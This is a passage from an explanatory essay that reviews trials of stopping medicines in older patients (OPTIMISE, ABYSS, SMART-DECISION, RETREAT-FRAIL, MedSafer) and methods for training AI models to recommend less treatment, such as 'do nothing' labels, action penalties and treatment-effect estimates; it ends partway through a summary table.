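This is a large effect for a brochure, and large effects often shrink in repeat trials. Humphreys, Hagedorn and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering*, turned the brochure into a website with a personal tapering schedule and tested it on 161 patients of American veterans' clinics. Six months later, 12.2% of those offered the website had stopped, compared with 2.5% of those not offered it, or about one extra person in every ten. The method therefore works, though less well in this group, who were mostly men and had an average age of 62.

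Scores for sleep, anxiety and quality of life were about the same in both groups. This is only slightly reassuring, because just ten people in the website group stopped. Even if all ten had slept much worse, the average for 82 people would have changed little.

MedSafer is software for hospital doctors. It compares a patient's medicines, diagnoses and lab results with published guidance on safer prescribing for older people, then lists drugs to consider stopping, with tapering instructions where needed. *The MedSafer Study* (McDonald, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested it in 11 Canadian hospitals on 5,698 patients aged 65 or over who took at least five medicines. The typical patient took ten, like the woman in the example. All the hospitals began with usual care, and groups of them switched to the software's reports in a random order.

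With the reports, 55.4% of patients taking a potentially inappropriate medicine had at least one such medicine stopped by the time they went home, compared with 29.8% before. The increase was 22.2 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the groups. Two of the drugs the reports often flagged are on the woman's list.

| Flagged medicine | Stopped under usual care | Stopped with reports |
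|---|---|---|
| Sleeping tablets and similar sedatives | 20.4% | 40.1% |
| Stomach-acid drugs (proton-pump inhibitors) | 10.4% | 21.0% |
| Docusate, a stool softener that doesn't work | 39.9% | 63.9% |

The reports roughly doubled how often sleeping tablets were stopped, but most patients still went home with theirs. McDonald and colleagues cite SENATOR, a trial of computer-generated advice on 1,537 older patients, in which doctors were even less receptive and acted on less than 20% of the recommendations. Interviews suggested that the doctors were busy and did not want sole responsibility for an older person's medicines. Benetos similarly says on the podcast that a doctor who stops a drug sees any later problem as his own mistake, but if he leaves the drug alone he can attribute the problem to the disease.

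The extra stopping did not make patients measurably safer. In the month after they went home, 4.9% of patients in the MedSafer group had a harmful drug event, compared with 5.0% under usual care. McDonald and colleagues had expected a rate of about 15% and planned the trial to detect a fall of 4.8 percentage points. At the actual rate of about 5%, a fall that large would have required preventing nearly every event. Many of the drugs that doctors stopped, such as stool softeners, were useless rather than dangerous, so stopping them was unlikely to prevent harm such as bleeding within a month.

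The extra stopping did no measurable harm either. Of 49 harmful events that followed a reduction or interruption of a medicine, only one resulted from a MedSafer recommendation. About 93% of the medicines that doctors stopped with the software's help were still stopped a month later. The trial is good evidence that written rules can get doctors to stop more drugs than they otherwise would. The rules came from published guidance rather than these hospitals' past prescribing, so the software could recommend stopping a drug that nearly every doctor there continued.

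### A programme for whole health systems

While MedSafer gave advice about one patient at a time, Smarter Care Virginia tried to change the habits of entire health systems. Arnold Ventures' *When Less Is More* reports that an analysis of insurance claims had found that Virginia spent $747 million in 2017 on about two million services that did not improve patients' health. Six large health systems then volunteered for the programme, according to MedPath's *Smarter Care Virginia, Examining Low-Value Care in Virginia*. Their doctors received education and scorecards comparing their use of low-value services with their colleagues'. The programme covered nine such services, including routine electrocardiograms, laboratory tests before surgery and early scans for back pain.

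Mafi and colleagues compared the six systems with 12 others from 2019 to 2022 and published the evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2026. *A quality improvement program in Virginia reduced low-value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the share of patients receiving any of the nine services fell in both groups, but by 1.1 percentage points more in the programme. That is a relative reduction of 10.4%, so about 9.5% of patients in the programme received at least one of the services, instead of about 10.6% without it. Adverse events did not rise, and spending did not change significantly.

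The evaluation is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The comparison with other systems accounts for changes such as the pandemic only if they affected both groups equally, and systems that volunteer to reduce waste may already have been more willing to change. The evaluation also had limited power to detect a rise in adverse events. If one in every 100 patients who went without a service had been harmed as a result, the rate across all patients would have risen by only about 0.01 percentage points.

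Healio's *Choosing Wisely intervention decreases low-value care for older patients* (2024) describes a randomised study of a programme based on behavioural economics. The programme reduced low-value care for older adults and made doctors more likely to cut back diabetes drugs. Institutions can therefore change their own behaviour, if only modestly. Their later records will reflect that change, so a model that imitates those records should order slightly fewer low-value services than one trained on the earlier records.

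### How much worse is acceptable

A drug can be worth stopping even if the patient's health doesn't improve. The woman would have one fewer tablet to take and one fewer source of side effects. Researchers who study stopping treatment therefore often run a *non-inferiority trial*. They decide in advance on the largest loss they would accept, called the *margin*, and check whether the results rule out anything worse.

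Sheppard, Burt and colleagues (2020) reported the OPTIMISE trial in *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction vs usual care on short-term blood pressure*. They recruited 569 people in England aged 80 or over who took at least two blood pressure drugs and had a systolic pressure below 150. Family doctors removed one drug for half of them and continued usual care for the rest. The main outcome was the share of patients whose pressure was still below 150 after 12 weeks.

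Sheppard and colleagues set the margin at a ratio of 0.90, meaning that control after removing a drug had to be at least 90% as common as under usual care. Under usual care, 87.7% of patients had controlled blood pressure, so the lowest acceptable share was

0.90 × 87.7% ≈ 79%.

In the group that gave up a drug, 86.4% had controlled blood pressure. The adjusted ratio was 0.98, with a lower confidence limit of 0.92, which corresponds to about 81% of patients having controlled blood pressure. Removing a drug was non-inferior because this was above the 79% threshold.

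This result is still compatible with about seven in every hundred patients losing control of their blood pressure because a drug was removed. Showing that removal was better would have required the whole confidence interval to lie above 1. "No worse within the margin" is therefore a much weaker finding than "better", and how much weaker depends on the margin chosen. Sheppard and colleagues had no earlier evidence to guide that choice. They picked 0.90 because it would let a doctor tell patients that nine in ten would keep their blood pressure under control.

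Blood pressure is also only a stand-in for strokes, falls and deaths. Systolic pressure averaged 3.4 points higher in the group that stopped taking a drug. Twelve people in that group had a serious adverse event, compared with seven under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The later follow-up by Sheppard, Temple and colleagues is more informative. After a median of four years, 72% of the people assigned to stop a drug had died or gone into hospital, compared with 77% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' event rates over time, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). About half of the surviving patients in the reduction group were still taking fewer blood pressure drugs than at the start. The results show no sign of harm, but the follow-up had no non-inferiority margin and too few patients to reliably detect a rise of less than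 58% in the event rate.

A second analysis gave a more favourable hazard ratio of 0.80. It excluded everyone in the reduction group who had not stopped a drug or had restarted it within 12 weeks. But patients tend to restart a drug because their blood pressure rises or they feel ill, and the analysis did not exclude similar people from the usual-care group. The comparison was therefore no longer fully randomised and has some of the same problems as one based on ordinary records.

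### Two trials of stopping beta-blockers

Doctors often prescribe beta-blockers, which slow the heart, after a heart attack, and many patients take them for years. Two large trials tested stopping the drugs in patients whose hearts still pumped reasonably well, and reached different conclusions. *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction* (Silvain, Cayla and colleagues, 2024) reported the French trial, ABYSS, and *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reported the South Korean one, SMART-DECISION.

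| | ABYSS | SMART-DECISION |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,698 | 2,540 |
| Median follow-up | 3.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Events counted | Death, heart attack, stroke, any cardiovascular hospital stay | Death, heart attack, hospital stay for heart failure |
| Had an event after stopping | 23.8% | 7.2% (four-year estimate) |
| Had an event while continuing | 21.1% | 9.0% (four-year estimate) |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33) | 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13) |
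| Margin | 3 percentage points | Hazard ratio of 1.4 |
| Non-inferior? | No | Yes |

In ABYSS, stopping treatment raised the risk by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 5.5. The largest acceptable increase had been set at 3 points, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable one. It also found no improvement in quality of life, which was the main reason for stopping.

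Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each trial counted. The American College of Cardiology (2024) reports that 18.9% of the ABYSS patients who stopped had a cardiovascular hospital stay, compared with 16.6% of those who continued, while the stroke rate was 1.0% in both groups. *Impact of left ventricular ejection fraction on the effect of beta-blocker therapy* reports that the groups also had similar numbers of deaths and heart attacks, and attributes the gap to hospital stays for coronary problems. SMART-DECISION counted those stays only if the patient had a heart attack or heart failure.

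The extra hospital stays might reflect real chest pain that the drug had been preventing. But patients and doctors in ABYSS knew who had stopped the drug, and a doctor may be quicker to admit a patient with chest pain who has recently stopped a heart drug. The published totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The margins differed too. The Korean researchers allowed a hazard ratio of up to 1.4, which in their trial would have meant a four-year risk of about 12.4% after stopping instead of 9.0%. The upper limit of the hazard ratio in ABYSS was 1.33, so by the Korean margin ABYSS would have shown that stopping was non-inferior, even though its whole confidence interval lay above 1, meaning that stopping was significantly worse.

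*Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* cites a *target trial emulation*, which analyzes ordinary past records as if they came from a trial. It suggested that stopping beta-blockers after a year was safe. ABYSS did not confirm this, but SMART-DECISION did. A careful analysis of records can agree with a good trial, but nobody could have been sure that this one would before running a trial.

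A developer training a model on such outcomes has to choose which ones to count, as the two teams did. If every hospital stay reduces the model's reward, the ABYSS data favour continuing treatment. If only deaths, heart attacks and strokes count, the data give little reason to prefer either option.

### Stopping in frail and dying patients

Benetos and colleagues' own trial, RETREAT-FRAIL, included 1,048 residents of 108 French nursing homes. Their average age was 90, and all took at least two blood pressure drugs and had a systolic pressure below 130. Unlike OPTIMISE, RETREAT-FRAIL was a superiority trial. Following the PARTAGE finding, the researchers hoped gradually withdrawing the drugs would cut deaths by 25%.

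The trial did not show that stopping treatment reduces deaths. Over a median potential follow-up of a little more than three years, 61.7% of residents in the withdrawal group died, compared with 60.2% under usual care. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.21. Half of the residents in each group had a fall. The interval rules out the large benefit that the researchers had hoped for, but it does not rule out a 21% increase in the death rate, so the trial does not establish that stopping is no worse than usual care.

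The two groups also ended up with fairly similar treatment. Residents in the withdrawal group went from an average of 2.6 blood pressure drugs to 1.5, but those in the usual-care group also went down, from 2.5 to 2.0, and blood pressure differed by only about four points. The trial provides good evidence about modestly reducing treatment but little about stopping it entirely.

In a Dutch trial, DANTON, researchers tried to stop all blood pressure treatment in nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia, hoping to reduce symptoms such as agitation without reducing quality of life. According to *Effects of the discontinuation of antihypertensive treatment on neuropsychiatric symptoms* (2024), they had enrolled 205 of a planned 492 people when the safety board advised them to stop recruiting because of safety concerns and a lack of benefit. After 16 weeks, symptoms did not differ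 significantly between the groups. This result is evidence against training a model to assume that frail people should always take fewer blood pressure drugs.

The case for stopping is stronger when a drug takes years to help and the patient has only months to live. In 2015, Kutner and colleagues reported a trial of stopping statins in people whom doctors expected to live between one month and a year. *Outcomes of deprescribing for people with life-limiting conditions* lists 189 patients who stopped and 192 who continued. On average, they were about 74 years old and took more than 11 other medicines. *Sex-Differences in Discontinuation of Statin Treatment in Cancer Patients* gives the two groups' death rates as 23.8% and 20.3%, which were not significantly different. *Deprescribing in Palliative Cancer Care* adds that cardiovascular events did not differ either and patients who stopped rated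 their quality of life higher.

In groups this size, chance alone could easily produce an eight-percentage-point gap in death rates, so the trial could have missed a real difference. The patients also knew whether they had stopped, and may have felt better partly because they expected to. Even so, this is one of the stronger cases for stopping, because a statin could offer only a small benefit in those months.

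### What a model could learn from a withdrawal trial

A withdrawal trial can supply a fair estimate of what happens when patients stop treatment, which a model trained on ordinary records usually lacks. In the earlier sleeping-tablet example, only five of 1,000 patients had stopped, so the conservative rule with c = 1 reduced the score for stopping by 0.45. If a trial had assigned 500 people to stop and 500 to continue, the rule would have reduced both scores by about 0.04, so it would have chosen the option with the better average result.

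Trials of starting a drug are not a good substitute for trials of stopping it. On the podcast, the geriatrician Mike Steinman describes trials which found that starting aspirin did more harm than good in older people without heart disease. A few participants were already taking aspirin, and the trials randomly assigned them to continue or stop. For them, continuing seemed to be better. Steinman suggests that the body may adapt to a drug, so that withdrawing it has effects of its own. Long-term users have also tolerated the drug, since those who had bad reactions have mostly stopped taking it. The finding about continuing aspirin is tentative because it comes from a small part of each trial. But a model trained only on the results for starting might wrongly recommend that long-term users stop.

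The model would also have to learn how the researchers stopped the drugs. In RETREAT-FRAIL, a senior doctor first identified the drugs that each resident could not safely do without. Doctors then withdrew the others one at a time, halving the dose of certain drugs before stopping them. If systolic pressure reached 160, which happened to seven people, they restarted the last drug stopped at half dose. In OPTIMISE, doctors checked patients after four weeks and restarted the drug if their pressure stayed too high. These trials support stopping with follow-up, but they don't show that a model can safely recommend stopping to a patient whom nobody will check.

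A trial mainly measures an average effect, but a model has to give advice about individual patients. OPTIMISE assigned 282 people to stop taking a drug. If a developer sorted them into 20 types of patient, each type would have about 14 people, too few to tell who benefits. The patients were also not typical, because their doctors had picked them as likely to benefit from taking less medication and only 739 of the 6,194 people the researchers invited came to a screening appointment.

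Records can help with this last problem. Christiaens, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control*, used family practice data to estimate the characteristics of the 798,179 people in England aged 80 or over on at least two blood pressure drugs. About 25% of them were frail, compared with 11% of the OPTIMISE patients. The researchers then gave more weight to the trial patients who resembled the people the trial had under-represented. After this adjustment, the hazard ratio for hospital admission or death was 0.94, almost the same as the original 0.93.

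This approach uses records to describe patients and the trial to estimate the effect of stopping, so the comparison with continuing is still based on random assignment. However, 64 frail trial patients had to represent about 203,000 frail people. Weighting also can't show how stopping affects people the trial excluded, such as those whose dementia left them unable to consent.

Most drugs have no withdrawal trial large enough to use in this way. Sheppard, Temple and colleagues cite a review of stopping blood pressure drugs that found only six trials, with 18 deaths in total. *Outcomes of deprescribing for people with life-limiting conditions* includes a trial of withdrawing Parkinson's drugs that had 11 patients and lasted a month. Steinman points out that drug companies have no reason to pay for such research.

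Larger trials are coming. *Rationale and design of 'discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults'* describes a trial of 1,800 patients who, unlike Kutner's, need not be near the end of life. *Optimising Prescription of Treatment In older patients with Mild hypertension* describes a successor to OPTIMISE with 3,014 participants, all frail or at high risk of side effects. Researchers will count emergency hospital admissions and deaths over a year.

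OPTIMISE is the closest match for the 82-year-old woman. If her systolic pressure is below 150, the trial supports stopping one of her two blood pressure drugs and checking her after four weeks. The evidence on her sleeping tablet is weaker. In the MedSafer trial, patients whose doctors received reports had somewhat fewer falls after going home, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the doctors had also stopped many drugs other than sleeping tablets.

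## Ways to train a model to recommend less

Even if a hospital accepts the trial evidence on stopping blood pressure drugs, its model may still recommend continuing them. The evidence changes the model's advice only if a developer builds it into the training examples, the reward or the instructions. Developers and statisticians have worked out several ways to do this, but all of them need information that ordinary records rarely contain, such as a set of correct answers or a price for each test.

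### Labelling "do nothing" as an answer

The most direct method is to put "do nothing" on the list of possible answers and train the model on cases where that is correct. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) applied this method to student advising. Atkinson took records of 800 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, on four dates during their courses. For each date, a system had to choose among a call from a tutor, extra course material, a reminder, a lighter course load and no action. Atkinson wrote the rule that determined the correct answers. For example, the correct answer is a tutor call if a student's mark is below 40, and no action if the student has a mark of at least 60, submits work promptly and eventually passes.

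On day 56, the rule required action for 29.9% of the students, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recommended it for 73.5%. At a university with 10,000 students, that excess of 43.6 percentage points would mean about 4,360 needless contacts. On day 28, however, GPT-4o recommended action for almost exactly the right number of students, and another system built on the same model recommended it for too few.

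Atkinson gives two figures for how often GPT-4o chose the rule's answer on day 56, 89.8% and 51.9%. Only the lower one is possible, because GPT-4o chose to act on a share of students 43.6 percentage points larger than the rule did, so it must have differed from the rule on at least 43.6% of all students.

He also trained two much smaller models on students whom the rule had labelled. One, built from decision trees, acted at almost exactly the rule's rate on all four dates. The other, a neural network that reads a student's history in sequence, exceeded the rule's rate by 1.7 points on day 56 and 8.7 points on day 28. (These are results from a corrected version, which Atkinson tested on different students after discovering that he had first run the network with untrained weights.)

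The trained models had an easier task than these results suggest. They learned from the same rule that Atkinson used to score them, and their data included everything the rule depends on except whether the student eventually passed. Under this rule, that outcome can change the answer only for students with marks from 60 to just under 65 who rarely used the course website, and for students with several earlier attempts and a heavy course load. For everyone else, the answer follows from facts available on the day. A university that trusted the rule could apply it without training a model.

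GPT-4o had not seen the rule, so some of its excess recommendations come from applying a different standard from Atkinson's for when a student needs help. The records can't be used to decide which standard is better, because they don't show whether a student who passed without a call would have earned a better grade with one, or whether a student who failed would have failed anyway. Atkinson also discloses a commercial interest as founder and chief executive of the company that develops the kind of system he trained. The study is good evidence that a model can learn from labels to refrain in most cases, but it doesn't establish whether these labels were right.

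In medicine, the correct labels would often be rare as well as uncertain. A developer can make up for this by counting each rare case several times during training. If k of n indistinguishable patients stopped a drug, and training counts each of them w times, the model learns to recommend stopping with probability

q = wk / (wk + n − k).

Five of the 1,000 patients in the sleeping-tablet example stopped taking the tablets. With w = 1, the model recommends stopping 0.5% of the time. This rises to 19% with w = 47, the largest weight Atkinson reports for his rare actions, and to 50% with w = 199. The developer can get any rate by choosing the weight, so the weight needs a justification from outside the records, as resampling did in the diabetes study.

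### Correcting the model with a prompt

Atkinson also tried to correct GPT-4o without training it. He reduced the randomness of its answers and wrote a new prompt for a version that looked up text about each student. In the prompt, he stated that most students need no intervention, explained when to use each action, and included at least two examples in which the right answer was to do nothing. On day 56, the system went from acting on too many students, by 28.2 points, to acting on too few, by 5.6 points. It also acted on too few students on the other three dates, by 1.6 to 6.7 points.

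Atkinson's results support a milder conclusion than his own, which is that prompting is trial and error and cannot replace training. An error of 5.6 points is much smaller than one of 28.2, although missing a struggling student may do more harm than phoning one who is doing well. The comparison is rough, because the rule's own rate of action on day 56 is 23.8% in this test and 29.9% in the main one. A strict prompt also removed most of the excess spending in the *NEJM AI* study of care plans.

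### When a language model does the grading

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and can then train on the grades. Atkinson had a language model rate each system's recommendations and reasoning. The judge scored a GPT-4o system that queried a database higher than the one that looked up text, even though the database system chose the rule's answer less often (56.3% of the time on average, compared with 65.4%). He concludes that such judges reward fluent answers that recommend too much.

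The judge's scores seem to depend largely on the writing, not on whether the student needed any action. Atkinson reports two sets of scores, which disagree in several places, but in both the highest score goes to a trained system that hardly over-prescribed. The database system also over-prescribed less than the text system on average across the four dates. The clearest evidence comes from two systems that made identical decisions and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation. In the main set of results, one scored 0.849 and the other 0.918.

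That would still be a serious fault in a training signal. Rewarding a model with these scores would not train it to refrain from recommending action. If a confident plan also reads better than a sentence saying that nothing is needed, the scores would train the model to recommend action more often.

### Charging for each action

Reinforcement learning allows a developer to discourage acting without labelling any case as "do nothing". The developer subtracts a charge from the reward each time the model acts:

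reward = outcome − c × number of actions.

Suppose doctors decide each morning, for five days, whether to order a blood count for a patient. The patient's condition changed just before the first morning, so that day's result is worth 3 units to the doctors. The patient's condition doesn't change over the next four days, so each of those results is worth half a unit.

| Charge per test (c) | Test every day | Test on the first day only | Never test |
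|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| 4 | −15 | −1 | **0** |

With no penalty, the model learns to test daily, because even a nearly useless result has some value. With a penalty of 1, it drops the four routine tests and keeps the valuable one. With a penalty of 4, it drops that one too.

For a treatment, the charge raises the treatment threshold. Treating now pays only if pB − (1 − p)H is greater than c, which means

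p > (H + c) / (B + H).

With B = 10 and H = 2, a charge of 1 raises the threshold from 17% to 25%. The higher threshold is right if c stands for a burden that H leaves out, such as clinic time. If H already includes that burden, the charge counts it twice and the model will recommend treatment for too few people.

The developer also has to decide what counts as an action. If the penalty applies to every change in a patient's orders, the model incurs it for stopping the 82-year-old woman's sleeping tablet but not for continuing it, so the penalty would help keep her on all ten medicines. A penalty for each day on a drug would instead push the model toward fewer medicines, as intended.

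### Fewer blood tests in intensive care

Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, used this method to decide, hour by hour, whether to order four common blood tests. They had records of 6,060 admissions. Their reward has four parts. A test earns credit if the patient's organ function has just worsened sharply, if doctors start a treatment in the next hour, or if the result is likely to differ from the last one. All three parts are zero when the model orders nothing, so the only reason to refrain is the fourth part, a cost of

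exp(−Δ/6),

where Δ is the number of hours since the last test of the same kind. Repeating a test after one hour costs 0.85, after six hours 0.37 and after a full day 0.02. The cost therefore discourages rapid repeats but makes a useless daily test almost free.

Cheng and colleagues estimated each of the four parts separately instead of adding them together. They recommended a test only if, on every part, ordering it looked at least about as good as not ordering it. They then relaxed this requirement for cost until the model recommended about as many tests in the training data as doctors had ordered. They also added a test at the end of any 24-hour period in which the model had recommended none.

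On the remaining admissions, the model recommended 44% fewer white blood cell counts than doctors had ordered (12,358 instead of 22,172) and 27% fewer lactate tests. Since Cheng and colleagues had matched the totals during training, much of this reduction probably comes from how they counted. When the model recommended a test several times before the doctors next ordered one, they counted only the first recommendation. They argue that this is fair because the model would not have repeated a recommendation that doctors had followed. That is reasonable, but it makes the 44% a guess about what would have happened if doctors had followed the model's advice.

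For three of the four tests, the model's first recommendation in the 48 hours before a major treatment also came at least four hours before the doctors' first order, on average. Earlier results would be useful if they led to earlier treatment, but past records can't show whether they would. In 2019, CLN Stat, a laboratory medicine newsletter, reported that the researchers planned to start using the method at Penn Medicine, a hospital system in Philadelphia, within a few years.

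Later work put medical rules into the reward as well. Ji, Amaral and colleagues (2025), in *ExOSITO*, trained a model to choose each day among ten blood tests, using 57,212 intensive care stays from an American hospital and 32,216 from a Swiss one. Its reward is

information − β₁ × rule violations − β₂ × cost,

where β₁ and β₂ set how much the penalties matter. The rules define a minimum, such as a blood count for any patient whose haemoglobin is below 7. Tests that the rules required made up only about 30% of what doctors ordered. The model also had to stay close to combinations of tests that doctors had used for similar patients.

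On a scale where ordering all ten tests costs 1, the model's choices cost 0.66 in the American data and 0.52 in the Swiss data, compared with 0.67 and 0.55 for the doctors. The model missed about half as many required tests as the doctors did. So it chose somewhat better tests but hardly fewer of them, even though its reward included a penalty for cost. Without the requirement to stay close to past practice, its costs rose to 0.80 and 0.57, more than the doctors spent, because the reward for information outweighed the penalty for obtaining it.

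Ji and colleagues also note that nobody recorded how useful doctors found each test, so they scored the model with measures taken from its own reward. A model that scores well has learned what the developer asked for, but doctors might value different tests.

A developer can set a limit on spending instead of a charge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (Yu and Li, 2023) describes a model trained to choose groups of tests one after another to reach the most accurate diagnosis within a budget. In tasks such as detecting acute kidney injury, it matched the best existing methods and reduced testing costs by up to 85%. But these tasks, like the cases given to Microsoft's diagnostic system, have definite answers, which many ordinary visits lack.

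### Estimating the benefit of treating

A charge helps only if the model has a fair estimate of what happens when doctors don't act. Statisticians estimate this directly. For patients with characteristics x, the effect of a treatment is

τ(x) = E[Y | treated, x] − E[Y | untreated, x],

where Y is the outcome and higher is better. The formula is valid only with overlap and without unrecorded confounding.

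A standard rule, which Gutman and colleagues describe, recommends treatment whenever τ(x), the estimated benefit to the patient, is zero or more. It therefore recommends a drug even to a patient who is expected to gain nothing from it. To account for the burden of treatment, a developer could require τ(x) to be greater than a positive threshold c.

The choice of algorithm can also change how much treatment the model recommends. If a single model predicts everyone's outcome and the drug is one input among hundreds, the model may give the drug almost no weight and estimate an effect near zero. If there is any penalty for recommending treatment, the model would then advise against a drug that works.

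Gutman and colleagues suggest calculating a range for τ(x) that allows for chance and for a hidden confounder of some assumed strength. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system makes no recommendation and defers to the doctor. This leaves any habit of over-treatment in place, as it does in cases where all doctors agree. A hospital could instead make stopping the default whenever the evidence is this unclear, so that continuing the drug would require evidence that it helps.

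### Choosing when to treat

A doctor can also wait and decide later. Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2019), in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*, developed a method for this choice, which measures every policy against never treating. At each visit, it estimates the value of starting treatment now, minus the value of starting at the next visit. The total advantage of starting at visit s over never starting is the sum of these differences from s to the last visit, T:

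advantage = Σ (valueₜ of starting now − valueₜ of starting next time), for t = s to T.

Suppose a patient has three visits. At the last one, "next time" means never.

| Visit | Gain from starting now, not next time | Total gain over never starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 + 3 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 1 = **4** |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A model that compared only "treat today" with "never treat" would recommend starting treatment at the first visit, because 2 is better than 0. Adding the option to wait shows that starting at the second visit is twice as good. Leaving that option out can make a model recommend treatment too early even if all its estimates are correct.

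The same calculations work for stopping a treatment if the labels "treated" and "untreated" are swapped, as Nie and colleagues point out. For the 82-year-old woman's sleeping tablet, the baseline would be staying on it indefinitely, and the method would estimate the gain from stopping this month compared with next month. The method does not penalise rare decisions, so it does not favour continuing, as conservative methods can. Its estimates would still be unreliable if hardly anyone in the records had stopped.

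The method needs data on patients who went untreated for some time. If doctors start 5% of the untreated patients on a drug each month, 54% are still untreated after a year, and a researcher can see how they fared. If doctors start half of them each month, only about one in 4,000 is still untreated after a year. The method also assumes no unrecorded confounding.

The method applies to fewer problems than general reinforcement learning, because it covers only cases where the doctor acts once. After a treatment starts, it continues, so the method can't represent a short course of antibiotics or a doctor who starts a drug and later withdraws it. Nie and colleagues tested the method on two sets of simulated patients.

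### Using withdrawal trials for training

A withdrawal trial randomly assigns people to stop or continue, so a developer could use the same formulas on its data with far less risk of confounding. But most such trials ask one group to stop at the start, so they compare stopping immediately with continuing and provide no fair comparison with stopping six months later. Researchers would have to randomise the stopping date to learn the best time to stop. Like OPTIMISE, these trials may also be too small to show which types of people benefit.

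Researchers have come close to training a model on trial data of this kind. One of Nie and colleagues' simulations imitates a randomised trial with several treatments and some deaths, but the patients and treatment effects are artificial. The study that reweighted the OPTIMISE results to represent frailer people used real patients' data, but it estimated an average effect and did not train a model to advise individuals.

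A smaller trial could still be used to check a model that learned from records. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of people who stop a drug will be hospitalized within a year, compared with 10% of those who continue, but in a trial of similar people the figure is 10% in both groups. The developer would then have good reason to suspect that the model's higher figure reflects the poor health of people who stop rather than the effect of stopping, and could correct the estimate or prevent the model from giving advice about that drug.

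### Learning which treatments to avoid

Finding some of the bad treatments is easier than finding the best one. In their 2021 work on "medical dead-ends", Fatemi and colleagues trained a model to find bad treatments. A dead-end is a condition in which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. If a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability λ, a safe policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ.

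To learn these probabilities, the model receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discount for later events. The value of a treatment, Q, is then the negative of the probability that the patient will die even with the best possible care afterwards, and the policy may choose the treatment with probability at most 1 + Q. For example, if a large dose of a drug has a value of −0.3, the policy may choose it at most 70% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to intensive care records of patients with sepsis.

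A model of this kind can warn against a common treatment, which a model that copies doctors would rarely do. However, it is designed to avoid fatal mistakes rather than to reduce treatment in general, and it may warn against withholding treatment if that could also lead to a dead end. It would also be of little help with the woman's sleeping tablet, since a fall that breaks her wrist is harmful but does not make her death inevitable. Like other models trained on sepsis records, it may also wrongly attribute the deaths of very sick patients to the large doses they receive.

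### Written rules for stopping

A developer can also give a language model written criteria for stopping drugs, such as the STOPP checklist, without training it further. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), Socrates, Wright and colleagues did this at Yale with GPT-4o, using the records of 92 emergency department patients aged 65 or over who took a total of 626 oral medicines.

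A panel of six doctors and a pharmacist reduced 180 written criteria to 81. They kept the criteria that covered drugs posing a serious risk and that a computer could check against the records. GPT-4o then looked for any criterion that mentioned the patient's drug, and read the patient's notes and test results to decide whether the criterion applied. Two medical students did the same task, and emergency physicians settled the disagreements.

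GPT-4o did well at finding relevant criteria, and when it disagreed with the students, it was right more often than they were. It did much worse at applying the criteria. It found 76% of the drugs that patients should have stopped, but only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct. In one case, it recommended stopping a blood thinner for a patient who had recently had a blood clot.

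Socrates and colleagues attribute 54.5% of the errors to complicated conditions in the criteria and 39.3% to unclear cases, such as those with missing information. One criterion advises stopping a type of diuretic if the patient has certain abnormal salt levels or a history of gout. One patient's current salt levels were missing, but GPT-4o recommended stopping the drug because the patient had kidney disease, which can affect salt levels. The researchers also let the model abstain when it was unsure, but this helped only a little because its measured confidence in its advice about stopping never fell below 54.5%, even when it was wrong.

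The standard of correctness was not very firm either. In a preliminary test, the two students often disagreed about which drugs to stop. The physicians reviewed only the cases where GPT-4o and a student differed, so if GPT-4o and the student made the same mistake, it counted as correct.

At Yale, Socrates and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each drug separately and gave it a list of reasons for stopping. The model, which recommended action for most of Atkinson's students, recommended stopping too many drugs. Gottesman and colleagues' model likewise overused breathing tubes when a tube was the only treatment it could recommend. A developer who wants a model to stop the right drugs may therefore need to also give it reasons for continuing them.

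*RxReduce* (Michaels, Evans and colleagues, 2026) did this for one class of drug, the stomach-acid drugs that the 82-year-old woman and many other patients take. The system follows a published flow chart with three answers: continue, deprescribe or stop. Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, is a reason to continue. If doctors started the drug only to prevent stress ulcers in intensive care, they should stop it once the patient leaves intensive care.

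Most of the work is finding out why a patient takes the drug. A long hospital stay can produce thousands of notes, too many for a language model to read at once, so the model first summarises each note and marks whether it is relevant. A search tool then selects notes for the final decision. On 43 cases, six of which the team had made up, the system gave the right answer in 37. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.70 when it searched the original notes without summaries and 0.66 when it used only the summaries.

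With only 43 cases, 37 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%. Michaels and colleagues also compared their three versions on those same cases, which tends to make the best version look better than it is. A pharmacist on the team checked the labels, but no outside doctor did. The F1 score doesn't distinguish stopping a drug the patient needs from continuing one that is useless, though these errors can have very different consequences.

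The system might help with the woman's stomach-acid drug by searching for the reason an earlier doctor started it, which her current doctor doesn't know. But if the search finds no reason in this hospital's notes, the earlier doctor may still have had one and written it down somewhere else.

### What each method needs

The methods can work together. Ji and colleagues combined written rules with a penalty for testing, and a trial could provide an estimate of the effect of stopping a drug for a model that also penalizes each day on it. A hospital choosing between the methods would have to consider what it can provide, such as written rules or trial results.

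| Method | What someone must supply | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Label "do nothing" as an answer | Correct answers for past cases | Student records (Atkinson) |
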